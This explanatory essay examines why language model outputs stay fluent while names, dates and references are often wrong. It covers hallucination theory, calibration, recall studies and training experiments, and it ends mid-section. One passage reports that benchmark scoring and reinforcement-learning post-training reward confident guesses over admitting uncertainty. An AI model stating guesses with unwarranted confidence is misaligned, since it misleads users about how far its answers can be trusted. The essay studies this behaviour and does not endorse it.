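# Why fluent form and factual content come apart in language model outputs

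## What it means for form and factual content to come apart

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of a text. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini produce grammatical prose in almost any genre, from obituaries to case summaries. They are much less reliable with names, dates, numbers and references, and their errors read as smoothly as correct details. Below are the opening of an encyclopedia biography and an entry from a list of references. Both are invented, and the words a writer would have to look up are in bold.

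> **Maren Holtby** (born **14 March 1931** in **Hull**; died **2 June 2004**) was a **British botanist** best known for work on **upland mosses**.

> **Holtby, M.**, and **Achterberg, J.** (**1968**). **Water retention in upland moss carpets**. **Journal of Moorland Botany**, vol. **12**, pp. **201–219**.

The words in plain type belong to the genre template, the recurring frame of a kind of text. In the reference, the template consists mostly of order and punctuation, with few words. Each bold stretch fills a slot, a place for one particular fact.

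If a real Maren Holtby had been born on 9 November 1934 in Leeds, the biography would be false in two places but would read just as well. The reference would look no worse if its volume number were changed from 12 to 14. The template does limit what can go in a slot: "born" needs a date, the death must come after the birth, and page numbers must go up. A writer who had learned only the form would get all of that right and still have no idea which date to put. All 365 possible birthdays fit the slot, but as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, every person has one correct birthday and 364 incorrect ones.

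"Form" means everything that makes a text read well and fit its genre, including grammar, tone, layout and the expected order of parts. "Factual content" means the text's checkable claims. The two come apart when a text succeeds at one and fails at the other, or when training improves one and leaves the other unchanged.

### How a model learns to write such sentences

Models work on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The model assigns a probability to every token it could produce next. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example "Instead of turning left, she turned ___", where "right", "around" and "back" are all plausible. The program picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

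Pretraining is the stage in which the model learns these probabilities from a very large body of text. At each position, the training procedure adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the token that actually came next more probable. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token. The penalty is about 0.7 for a probability of 0.5 and about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. The same formula applies to a comma and to a year of birth, and it does not measure whether a claim is true.

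Training still rewards factual accuracy to some extent. Where the text gives Holtby's true year of birth, 1934, a model that predicts it receives a smaller penalty than one that predicts "1931". But the corpus contains "was born in" millions of times and may contain Holtby's birthday only once, in an obituary. Kalai and colleagues prove that one-off facts like this lead to errors that recurring patterns such as grammar do not.

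A base model is a model at the end of pretraining. When it answers a question from its weights alone, without documents or web search, this is closed-book recall. Many deployed assistants can search, which turns part of the task into reading. Researchers usually switch search off when they test what a model has learned.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), it changed the form of an answer but kept the same fact. Lambert gave two models the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base continued with George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and a note about calendars. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

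In Lambert's account, developers first train the model on example answers, which teach it the question-and-answer format. Next they collect people's judgements of which of two answers is better and use them to train a reward model. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher with the reward model. Lambert describes this preference stage as largely a matter of style. Many developers now add training on tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics.

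The reward model is a language model that gives each answer a score, and training fits these scores to people's choices. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that only the difference between two scores matters, so raters never have to agree on an absolute scale. In the standard version, if one answer scores *d* points more than another, the predicted chance that a person prefers it is 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*)), or about 88% for a two-point lead. An answer's truth affects the scores only to the extent that raters noticed it, and a rater who does not know when Holtby was born will judge the two birth dates alike.

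### Hallucination and calibration

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement by a model. In November 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked three assistants what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy", and Claude named a closed-end investment fund whose name did not match the letters. All three answers were wrong, and none of the assistants abstained, that is, declined to answer by saying it did not know.

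Researchers disagree about what counts as a hallucination. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) reviewed papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They argue that fluency is useless as a criterion because nearly everything a current model writes is fluent. They use confidence instead, counting a wrong answer as a hallucination if it expresses no doubt.

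Calibration is the match between confidence and the share of claims that prove correct. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. Suppose a model answers 200 questions about birth years, with 80% confidence on 100 of them and 40% on the rest. It is calibrated if about 80 answers in the first group and about 40 in the second are right. That model is still wrong about 80 times, and it can state those errors in the same fluent sentence form as the 120 or so correct answers. Its confidence levels indicate which answers are more likely to be wrong, but that information may not appear in the text.

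One way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it the same question many times. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues group the answers that mean the same thing ("Paris", "It's Paris") and take the largest group's share as the confidence. If 70 of 100 answers mean Paris, the confidence is 70%. They group answers by meaning to remove the wording, which also removes most of the form.

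### Formal and functional competence

The best-known version of this distinction comes from cognitive science. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes formal competence, the knowledge of a language's rules and regularities, from functional competence, the ability to use language in the world. Formal competence includes knowing which sounds can form a word, how word parts combine, what words mean and how they form sentences. Functional competence includes reasoning, knowledge of facts, keeping track of a situation and social understanding.

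Mahowald and colleagues base their case on evidence from the human brain. People with severe aphasia, a loss of language usually caused by a stroke, may still play chess and solve arithmetic problems. People with semantic dementia are more like language models because they go on speaking but lose track of facts such as the usual colour of a pumpkin. Mahowald and colleagues argue that language models have near-human formal competence in English but patchy functional competence. On a test that pairs grammatical sentences with ungrammatical ones, a model trained on roughly as many words as a child hears scored 86%, compared with 89% for people. Their assessment of reasoning is now out of date because post-training has greatly improved how well models reason. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) make that point in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*,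 which tests whether the two competences use different circuits inside the network.

The form of a genre includes more than formal competence in this sense. Mahowald and colleagues concentrate on how words make sentences, and they report that the brain's language network does not seem to track structure above the clause. They class predicting line breaks as outside ordinary linguistic competence, but layout is a large part of what makes text look like a reference. The rule that the volume number comes before the pages is not a rule of English, and under their scheme it arguably counts as knowledge of the world. Both the reference's template and its false volume number would then fall under functional competence. A result about grammar and facts therefore does not automatically apply to templates and slots.

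*Large Language Models* (2023), an essay on the debate over machine understanding, sets the formal and functional pair beside another familiar distinction, the one Emily Bender and Alexander Koller draw between linguistic form and meaning outside language. Under their distinction, the characters "14 March 1931" also count as form, and the question is whether a model connects them with anything beyond text. The narrower question about slots is whether those characters are the right ones.

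### Three explanations for a false slot

A model can learn a sentence template without learning the fact that fills it. Suppose the training text never gave Holtby's birthday. The model has still learned to predict a date after "born on", so it spreads its probability over the calendar, with no day much above 1 in 365. The program that generates the text picks one anyway, and the sentence is fluent but almost certainly wrong, even though the model's probabilities were well calibrated.

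A **wording-bound fact** is one the model has learned but can produce only in contexts that resemble the text it learned from. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) designed a test to distinguish such facts from ones the model never learned. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and gave 13 models the passage leading up to each one. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could complete the passage or answer a question placed at its end. Then they removed the passage and asked four questions, two in the original direction and two reversed (for example, from the Boardwalk club to the band Oasis instead of from Oasis to the club). GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95–98% of the facts, yet the strongest models failed to recall 26–34% directly. When the models wrote out intermediate reasoning first, the failures fell to 11–12%.

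The size of that gap is partly due to the scoring, since a fact counted as encoded after one success but counted as recalled only after success on all four questions. "Wording" here also includes the direction of the question. Plain rephrasing made no significant difference in any of 104 statistical tests, but reversing the question did. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts in the original direction and 74% in reverse.

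In a **rewarded guess**, the fact, or the model's doubt about it, is available inside the network, but training has favoured a confident answer. Kalai and colleagues make this argument about benchmarks, the tests developers use to compare and select models. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for an error or an abstention. A guess with a 20% chance of being right therefore earns 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. If errors lost a point, the same guess would average −0.6 points and abstaining would be the better choice.

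This explanation has two parts, and each needs its own evidence. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) trained a truth probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity and predicts whether an answer is correct. For 9% of about 1,700 questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every false candidate, although the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts. So a model can hold a fact internally without stating it in its output. But all three models in the study had already been through post-training, and without a comparison with base models, the result cannot show that rewards caused this. A fact that the model can recall only under certain wordings might produce the same result. Nakkiran and colleagues did compare base and post-trained models, but on uncertainty. They found that base models giving short answers were well calibrated, meaning that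 their confidence matched their accuracy, and that post-training with reinforcement learning systematically worsened this match.

The explanations make different predictions:

| Test | Missing fact | Wording-bound fact | Rewarded guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reword or reverse the question, or restore the original passage | The error remains | The right answer appears in some versions | The tone stays confident unless the instructions invite doubt |
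| Read the internal activity | No sign of the true answer | Signs of it that vary with the context | The true answer, or doubt, that the output does not show |
| Compare rare subjects with common ones | More errors on rare subjects | More errors on facts stated in few ways | Confidence falls less than accuracy does |
| Compare the model before and after post-training | Much the same gaps | Better access if training includes varied questions | Confidence becomes a worse guide to accuracy |
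| Look for a cure | More text about the fact, or a document to read | More varied statements of it, or time to reason | Rewards that make abstention worthwhile |

A fact's rarity does not show whether a model lacks it or has encoded it but can recall it only with certain wording. In tests by Calderon and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of facts from the least-visited Wikipedia pages and 99.5% from the most-visited. Among the encoded facts, it directly recalled 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones. Most of this model's apparent ignorance of obscure subjects was therefore difficulty recalling facts it had encoded.

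All three explanations can hold at once, for different errors and even for a single one. Kim and colleagues sorted the wrong closed-book answers of two fairly small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, by asking each question again in about ten paraphrases, with varied instructions and settings. For 62% of the errors, at least one version produced the correct answer, as we would expect if recalling the fact depends on the wording. For 36%, no version did. When the researchers added an instruction that allowed "I don't know", this second group shrank to 4% and the share with an expression of doubt rose from 2% to 32%, so in those cases the models could express doubt even though they could not produce the fact.

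Both criteria are generous, since one correct answer or one admission of doubt was enough to reclassify a question. The typical recoverable question got a correct answer in only 13–17% of its rewordings. An answer with a 15% chance on each try will appear at least once in ten tries about 80% of the time, so the 62% probably includes both strongly and weakly remembered facts, along with some lucky guesses.

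Training can also determine what a model writes when it doesn't know a fact. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, a 2024 paper from UC Berkeley and Google DeepMind, examined post-training examples that introduce information the base model had never learned. When a model later received an unfamiliar question, its made-up answers tended to mirror the responses in those examples. If the examples answered with "I don't know", the model could learn to say that instead of inventing an answer, even though it still lacked the fact.

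## Theory: why a learner of text masters grammar but not one-off facts

A model cannot learn a birthday that its training text never gives, but this alone does not make it write a false one. A model would make no factual errors if it answered every question with "I don't know" or only copied passages from an accurate corpus. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues prove that a base model cannot avoid such errors if pretraining has worked as intended, so that its probabilities match those of real text. Their proof first appeared in the 2025 preprint *Why Language Models Hallucinate* and extends *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024), which did not cover questions or abstentions.

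### Using a writer as a judge

The proof compares two tasks, writing a text and judging whether a text is valid. Let *X* be the set of plausible texts, excluding gibberish. *X* splits into a set *V* of valid texts and a set *E* of errors, with sizes |*V*| and |*E*|. The training text is a sample from a distribution *p* that contains no errors. The model learns its own distribution, *p̂*, and its error rate, err, is the total probability that *p̂* gives to errors.

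In the judging task, half the texts come from *p* and are valid. The other half are errors picked at random, each with the same chance. A language model can do this job if we look up the probability it gives to each text and accept the text as valid when that probability is above 1/|*E*|. The share of wrong verdicts is err_iiv, where "iiv" stands for "is it valid?". The theorem is:

> err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |*V*| / |*E*| − δ

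The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability that the model assigns to the accepted texts and the total that *p* assigns to them.

The factor of 2 arises in both kinds of wrong verdict. When the judge accepts an error, that adds 1/(2|*E*|) to err_iiv. But the judge accepts only texts that the model writes with probability above 1/|*E*|, so the same error adds at least twice as much to err. When the judge rejects valid texts, they add half their training probability to err_iiv. The model's total probability of writing rejected texts is within δ of their total probability in *p*. Valid texts make up only a little of the model's total, since there are at most |*V*| of them and the model writes each with probability 1/|*E*| or less, so the rest must be errors.

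Pretraining tends to make δ small. If δ were large, multiplying the probabilities of all accepted texts by one common factor, then rescaling so that all probabilities sum to one, would lower the training loss. A training procedure that can make such a simple adjustment should already have made it. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's plots for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, in which the base model is well calibrated and becomes less so after reinforcement learning.

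The proof does not depend on predicting one word at a time, so the bound would apply equally to a model that produced whole documents at once. Models may also hallucinate because they produce the start of a sentence before they have an ending for it, as many people suspect, but fixing that would not remove the bound.

### A birthday that never appears in training

In a talk with the same title as the preprint, Vempala (2025) summarized the theorem as meaning that a model will hallucinate if it cannot tell valid from invalid, but added that this cannot be quite right, because a model could always say "I don't know". The term δ accounts for this exception, as a worked example shows.

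Suppose someone asks for Maren Holtby's birthday, which is 9 November and appears in no training document. "I don't know" also counts as valid, so |*V*| is 2, |*E*| is 364 and the threshold is 1/364. Assume that texts about Holtby's birthday in the wider distribution *p* always give the date. Three possible models then compare as follows:

| What the model does | err_iiv | δ | Lower bound on err | Actual err |
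|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates | 0.5 | 0 | 0.995 | 0.997 |
| Always gives the same wrong date | 0.501 | 1 | None (below zero) | 1 |
| Always answers "I don't know" | 0.5 | 1 | None (below zero) | 0 |

The even spread gives each date a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold, so the judge rejects them all. Its only mistake is rejecting the true date, which carries half the weight of the test, so err_iiv is 0.5. Because the judge accepts nothing, δ is 0, and the bound is 2 × 0.5 − 2/364, or about 0.995.

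The other two models are as badly calibrated as possible, and the bound gives no information about either, although one is always wrong and the other never is. A model must be miscalibrated to avoid errors on unseen facts, but miscalibration alone does not prevent them.

Choosing the accepted dates more cleverly would not help. Kalai and colleagues show that the judge's expected error on an unseen fact is one half no matter which dates it accepts. If it accepted 100 of the 365 dates, it would have a 265/365 chance of rejecting the true date and, on average, a 100/365 chance of accepting a false one. The two kinds of mistake are weighted equally, so the expected error is the average of these chances, which is exactly 1/2.

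### Facts that appear only once

The Good-Turing estimate, which goes back to Alan Turing and was published by I. J. Good in 1953, estimates how often facts missing from a corpus would come up, without requiring a list of them. Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them concern people whose birthday appears nowhere else in it. The estimate is that the next such statement from the same source has a 20% chance of concerning someone whose birthday the corpus doesn't contain. The reasoning is to treat one of the 1,000 statements, chosen at random, as the next one. It concerns someone new if none of the other 999 gives that person's birthday, which is true of 200 of the 1,000 statements.

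Kalai and colleagues combine this estimate with the bound. The probability of meeting an unseen fact is close to the singleton rate, sr, which is the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. Each unseen fact contributes its full probability to 2 · err_iiv. If 20% of birthday facts are singletons, a base model should therefore get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The full result, which holds with at least 99% probability, is:

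> err ≥ sr − 2 / min|*E_c*| − (35 + 6 ln *N*) / √*N* − δ

Here *N* is the number of training examples and min|*E_c*| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. The third term is still large at a million training examples. With perfect calibration and a singleton rate of 20%, the bound then guarantees an error rate of at least about 8%, compared with about 19% for a billion examples.

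The 20% refers to errors on facts missing from the training data, not on the singletons, which only indicate how many facts are missing. Kalai and colleagues show that the bound is nearly tight by constructing a calibrated model that reproduces every birthday in its training data, even those that appear once, and guesses evenly among dates for everyone else. All its errors therefore concern people whose birthdays were not in the data. Real models surely fail on many singletons as well, which would add to the error rate.

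A larger corpus does not necessarily solve the problem. Kalai and Vempala point out that in many kinds of data, the share of items that appear exactly once stays roughly constant as the sample grows. New text repeats old facts, but it also adds facts that may appear nowhere else, such as details in obituaries and minutes of town meetings.

### Why spelling, grammar and templates escape

The preprint's examples for the judging task include the valid text "Greetings. How can I help?" and the error "Greatings. How kan eye help?" A model trained on thousands of uses of "can" and "help" can reject the second line without having seen it before, because what it learned from other sentences applies here too. So err_iiv is close to zero and the bound does not force any errors, whereas a model cannot work out Holtby's birthday from other people's birthdays.

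Models can learn genre templates, like spelling, because they recur across an enormous number of texts. For example, a date follows "born", and a volume number comes before the page numbers in a citation. It is unclear under Mahowald and colleagues' scheme whether such conventions belong to language or to knowledge of the world, but the argument holds either way. Some facts recur too. Models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, because the training text repeats them. The theory distinguishes what recurs from what does not, so it predicts a gap between form and factual content only because form nearly always recurs and many facts do not.

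A model must also be able to represent a grammatical pattern, so a low bound does not guarantee good grammar. Trigram models, dominant in the 1980s and 1990s, predicted each word from the two before it. Kalai and colleagues give the example of "She lost it and was completely out of…" and the same sentence beginning with "He". In both cases a trigram model predicts the next word from "out of" alone, so it cannot choose correctly between "her mind" and "his mind". Over the two sentences it must be wrong at least half the time, and more training text would not help. Kalai and Vempala note that trigram models mostly produced gibberish, so false statements were not their main problem.

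Today's models have weaknesses of this sort too. Asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten trials. It reads tokens such as "EEP" and "SEE" rather than individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons in writing before answering, spelled out the word and correctly counted one. Better models can avoid errors like these, but no model can work out an arbitrary date it has never seen.

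### Would a badly calibrated model do better?

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is inevitable only in base models, in response to news articles and research papers that have called it inevitable. A program that answered only from a fixed database and a calculator, and otherwise said "I don't know", would never hallucinate. Vempala likewise sees no reason in principle why post-training could not reduce the hallucination rate to zero, although benchmarks that reward guessing make this harder.

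Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, found that giving up calibration is not enough to prevent hallucination. They define innovation as the probability a model gives to statements outside its training data. Within the 2024 framework, hallucination requires innovation, and innovation leads to hallucination with high probability, whether or not the model is calibrated. The Holtby model that always gives the same wrong date is an example of innovation leading to hallucination. The database program is consistent with their result because it avoids hallucination by never going beyond its stored answers.

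The result depends on some strong simplifications. A "fact" in this framework is any statement that the source of the training text could produce, and all unseen statements are equally likely to be facts. That is reasonable for lunch orders and birthdays, but not for statements that a model can work out, such as a sum nobody has written down before. Kalai and Vempala explicitly exclude such statements from their theory.

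Miao and Kearns (2025) tested this relationship in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. They trained bigram models, which predict each item from the one before, on 10,000 film records containing an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. As the share of monofacts (the 2024 paper's word for facts that appear once) rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. This is consistent with the bound, which subtracts miscalibration, because miscalibration also rose.

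They then made models miscalibrated on purpose by repeating some of the training examples. In T5-Small, a small transformer fine-tuned on invented biographies, repeating 5% of the examples ten times in the last stage of training cut hallucinations by roughly 40%. Accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same, whereas it kept improving slowly under ordinary training. In two GPT-2 models, late repetition increased the hallucination rate, and early repetition reduced it by only 8–10%.

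These experiments support the direction of the effect the theory predicts better than its size. Miao and Kearns found that the strength of the relationship varied so much between models and datasets that they used the bound only as a qualitative guide. The test was also not entirely independent, since the published paper lists its reviewers as "A.K., OpenAI" and "S.S.V., Georgia Institute of Technology", which match the initials and affiliations of Kalai and Vempala.

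Another line of theory reaches a similar conclusion without relying on calibration. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan asked whether a learner that sees only valid strings from an unknown language, and gets no feedback on errors, can eventually produce new strings that are all valid. Das and Srivastava recount that it can, even though it may never be able to identify the language. Kalai and colleagues summarise this work and later work by Alkis Kalavasis and co-authors as a trade-off between validity and breadth. For broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data will either produce some invalid outputs or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. For example, a biographer can be both fluent and accurate by writing only about Einstein.

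The problem changes when the learner can get feedback on its outputs. In a 2018 paper that the preprint also discusses, Steve Hanneke and co-authors let the learner ask a person or other authority whether an output was valid. Their method kept invalid outputs to a minimum with a reasonable amount of data but needed an impractical amount of computation.

### Where the assumptions are weakest

The singleton result assumes that every answer is random and unrelated to the others, which isn't true of many slots. The name "Maren Holtby" suggests something about nationality and perhaps generation, so a model can do better than chance on "British botanist" without having read anything about her. The bound is also useless for slots with few options. It subtracts only 2/364 for a birthday but 2 for a yes-or-no question, which leaves no positive bound, so Kalai and colleagues need a separate theorem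 for multiple choice. The argument is strongest for dates, page numbers and other slots with many equally plausible answers.

It also assumes that people ask about the same things, in the same proportions, as the training text. Kalai and colleagues concede that this is unrealistic and expect higher error rates when the proportions differ. That seems right for users who ask about obscure people, but users who mostly ask about celebrities would encounter fewer unseen facts.

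The theorem counts a text as an error if it contains even one falsehood. If a biography makes ten claims, each with an independent 95% chance of being right, it has about a 40% chance of being an error. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that real documents, which contain many facts, might make hallucination less likely than their one-fact model implies.

### What the training loss rewards

The bound concerns a model at the end of training. A short calculation shows why training favours form along the way. With logarithms to base 2, the penalty for each token comes in bits, one for every halving of the probability. Take a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, and count "9" and "November" as one token each:

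| What the model has learned | Penalty for "9 November" | Where the saving applies |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31.2 bits | – |
| A day and month come next, spread over the calendar | 8.5 bits | Every biography |
| This person's birthday | Close to 0 | Only texts that give this person's birthday |

Learning the template therefore saves about 22.7 bits on this slot in every biography. Learning the general spread of birth dates also helps, though mostly with the year. A model that spreads its guesses over ten centuries needs about 10 bits for the year, while one that has learned that most subjects were born within a particular 150 years needs about 7.2. Birthdays are spread so evenly over the calendar that a model can save almost nothing more on the day and month without learning individual people's birthdays. Learning one person's birthday saves at most about 8.5 bits on average, and only when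 that person comes up.

In a corpus of a million biographies, each of a different person, learning the template saves 22.7 million bits on this slot, and learning Holtby's birthday saves 8.5 bits. Learning all the birthdays would save 8.5 million bits, more than a third of what the template saves. So learning facts does lower the loss when they are counted as a group, but the model has to learn a million of them separately, whereas every biography gives it another example of the same template.

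### How many facts a model can hold

Those million birthdays also take up 8.5 million bits of storage, and they can't be compressed, because no birthday helps predict another. In a study by Allen-Zhu and Li, reviewed in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, 2026), models stored about 2 bits of such information per parameter (model weight) after 1,000 exposures to each fact and about 1 bit after 100. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured about 3.6 bits per parameter in GPT-style models. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives the range as 2 to 4 bits.

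At 2 bits per parameter, a model with a billion parameters could hold about 235 million birthdays if it stored nothing else, not even the names. A lack of capacity therefore probably doesn't explain why a model misses any one kind of fact, although all kinds compete for the same space. Morris and colleagues found that models memorised their training data until they reached capacity. When the data exceeded that capacity, they memorised less of it and began to generalise. This fits the loss calculation, since a pattern that many texts share is a better use of limited space than one person's birthday.

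Basareh and colleagues argue that the usual estimates of how many facts a model can store are too low because earlier researchers trained too briefly and tuned their models too little. One such study estimated that memorising Wikidata, a large public database of facts, would take about a trillion parameters. Its researchers trained models for 50 to 200 passes over the data, although their own analysis showed recall still improving up to 1,000 passes. Basareh and colleagues gave tiny models up to 40,000 exposures to random facts. They found that for sets of 45 to 49,920 facts, the width a model needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of facts.

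That probably doesn't get around the limit, because their parameter count leaves out the embedding table, which holds a list of numbers for every name in the vocabulary and grows with the number of facts. Random facts cannot be compressed, so their information has to be somewhere in the weights, most likely in that table. All these figures also describe facts that appear at least 100 times in training. They measure how much a model can hold, not how much it retains from the single exposure that a one-off fact may get.

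### False answers about facts the training text repeats

Invented references are among the best-known hallucinations, but the singleton argument cannot explain them. People publish articles and books to make them known, so a title usually appears many times, in reference lists, on authors' web pages and in several indexes, and few references should be singletons. In the 2024 paper, Kalai and Vempala therefore found no statistical reason for a pretrained model to invent references. They suggested limited capacity as one possible cause, given everything else a model has to store.

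Kalai and colleagues offer a broader version of this idea: a neural network may be a poor way to store titles, less reliable than a database built from the same text. Their theorem allows for such errors, because a model that represents a class of facts badly will also classify them badly, which raises err_iiv. But the theorem does not predict the size of the effect, so someone has to measure it. A simpler cause of errors is that the training text repeats some falsehoods, such as popular misconceptions, which makes those wrong answers more likely.

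The theory's ideal learner can also recall anything it has seen, whereas the models that Calderon and colleagues tested often failed to recall Wikipedia facts they had encoded. But the singleton result is about facts that appear only once, for example in a local newspaper, and Wikipedia's contents are widely copied, so the study does not show how those models handle such facts.

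## Training experiments: when style and facts are learned, and what happens when facts are removed

The loss calculation for birthdays predicts that a model will learn the template of a biography before the facts about any one person. Some researchers have looked for this order by testing models repeatedly during training. Others have removed the facts from the training text or the training loss to see whether a model can learn the language without them.

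The first sign that models learn form before facts came from RoBERTa, a 2019 model that learns by filling in hidden words. In *Probing Across Time* (2021), Liu and co-authors tested copies of the model saved at many points in pretraining. It learned grammar early and retained it, but it learned facts and common sense more slowly, and how well it learned them depended more on the kind of text in the corpus. In *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (2021), Zhang and co-authors compared versions trained on different amounts of text. The models needed only 10 to 100 million words to learn most grammatical features, but far more to learn common sense and other skills.

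Such results are hard to interpret when the text is natural, because a model may infer a fact from the surrounding text instead of recalling it, and researchers rarely know how often the fact appeared in the training corpus.

### Three phases in learning about invented people

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, got around both problems by inventing everyone in the training data. Their standard population had 64,000 people, each with a unique three-part name and six attributes: date of birth, birthplace, university, degree subject, employer and current city. A program drew each value at random, so no one could guess it from the person's name or other attributes.

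To write a biography, the program chose a sentence template for each attribute, filled in the details and shuffled the six sentences. Each attribute had 25 templates, and for each person the program set five aside for testing. The model therefore had to give a familiar person's birthplace in a sentence it had never seen about that person, so it could not simply repeat a memorised one. The model was a transformer, the standard design for language models, with only 44 million parameters. It trained on about two million biographies, or roughly 32 per person.

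Every sentence mentioned the person and the kind of attribute before giving the value, so the loss on the value measured the model's knowledge directly. Zucchet and colleagues compared this loss with a "no knowledge" baseline, the loss of an ideal model that has learned the templates and how common each value is but knows nothing about any individual. With 100 degree subjects to choose from, this model gives each a probability of 1%, for a loss of 6.6 bits. Averaged over the six attributes, the baseline is about 9.8 bits. A model can get a lower loss only by learning about particular people.

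Training went through three phases:

1. **General statistics.** The model very quickly learned which values fit each slot and how common they were, which brought it to the baseline.
2. **Plateau.** The loss stayed at the baseline and the model got almost no attributes right, although it continued to read biographies of the same people.
3. **Individual facts.** The model began to connect people with their attributes, and its accuracy rose.

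Zucchet and colleagues varied the number of people from 4,000 to 256,000, and the plateau lengthened almost in proportion. They considered two explanations. Training might have got stuck at a point where small changes to the weights bring little improvement, or the model might have needed several biographies of the same person before it could learn that the values belonged to the name. The near-proportional growth supports the second explanation, since each person comes up half as often when the population doubles. The phases also appeared in models of 163 million and 400 million parameters and in a recurrent network, which has a different design.

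The model was still changing during the plateau, even though its loss was not. Transformers use attention to determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next prediction. To recall a birthplace, the model has to draw on the person's name. Zucchet and colleagues suspected that the plateau was the time the model needed to build a route from the name to the fact, similar to routes other researchers have found in large models. Until that route exists, the training signal from a wrong birthplace spreads over irrelevant words instead of reaching the name.

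To test the idea, they saved copies of a model at various stages of training, then trained new models from scratch, forcing each to use the attention patterns of one saved copy. With patterns from after the plateau, the new model had no plateau. Patterns from very early in training, at steps 500 and 1,000, were worse than those of an untrained model. At that stage the model was attending to words that identify the kind of attribute, such as "is a native of", and largely ignoring the name. That is enough to choose a plausible city, but in this set-up it temporarily slowed down learning which city was right.

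### How far the order carries over to real text

In real corpora, some people come up far more often than others. When Zucchet and colleagues introduced this imbalance by making some of their invented people more common, the plateau became shorter, up to a point. The model could develop the mechanism for recalling facts from names on the frequent people, then use it for everyone else. But it learned facts about the rare people more slowly because it read about them less often.

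Changing the mixture during training combined the advantages of both approaches. With 128,000 people, a model that started on a subset and then moved to the full population got 94.9% of attributes right. For comparison, Zucchet and colleagues trained a model on only 83,000 of these people. It learned their attributes almost perfectly, but this amounts to 63.3% of the full population.

A frontier model is therefore unlikely to have one long plateau during which it writes well-formed biographies without having learned facts about anyone. Its training text mentions celebrities constantly, so it probably builds the route for recalling facts early, then learns about different people at different rates. Zucchet and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Chang and co-authors of a large language model trained on natural text. Each encounter with a fact made the model slightly more likely to produce it,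 and the gain then faded until the next encounter. This learning is more gradual than the three phases, but the model can still learn the template for a rare fact from many other texts before it learns the fact itself.

The synthetic design also exaggerates the separation between form and facts, because Zucchet and colleagues deliberately made the attributes unrelated. In real text, a model that has learned the template can learn that British botanists tend to be born in Britain before it learns where a particular botanist was born. The experiment, like the singleton result, therefore applies best to arbitrary facts such as birthdays.

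### Confident errors arrive with knowledge

Zucchet and colleagues also tested the model on 16,000 invented people who never appeared in its training data. During the plateau, the model spread its probability over all the possible values for these people, as it did for everyone else. This was the best it could do without information about them. Soon after the plateau, it began to give more probability to particular values that were usually wrong. Its loss on the unseen people then rose above the baseline, which is the loss of a model with no information about any individual.

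In the Holtby example, the model went from spreading its guesses evenly over the calendar to favouring a few dates for no good reason, possibly because it treats an unfamiliar name as a variant of names it has stored. Zucchet and colleagues suggest that training the same network on more people would make unfamiliar people harder to tell apart from known ones, but they did not test this.

The model's overconfidence about people absent from its training data need not contradict the theory of Kalai and colleagues, in which pretraining produces a calibrated model. Their measure of calibration covers only texts from the training distribution, which does not include these people, so the training loss never penalised the model for overconfidence about them. But gradually adding new people during training made little difference, so a lack of new people cannot be the whole explanation.

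The model was still less confident about people who were absent from its training data than about people who appeared in it. Its internal probabilities therefore gave some warning of an error, even though the sentence had the same form in both cases. Zucchet and colleagues describe this part of their work as preliminary. They used a single training run per setting, as in most of their experiments after the first.

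### Training on text without names

If a model can learn form before facts, it may be able to learn form with hardly any facts. Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues tested this in *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) by training pairs of models. One was trained on ordinary text, and the other on the same text after a program had replaced the names with numbered placeholders, so that "Barack Obama was born in" became something like "Person74 was born in".

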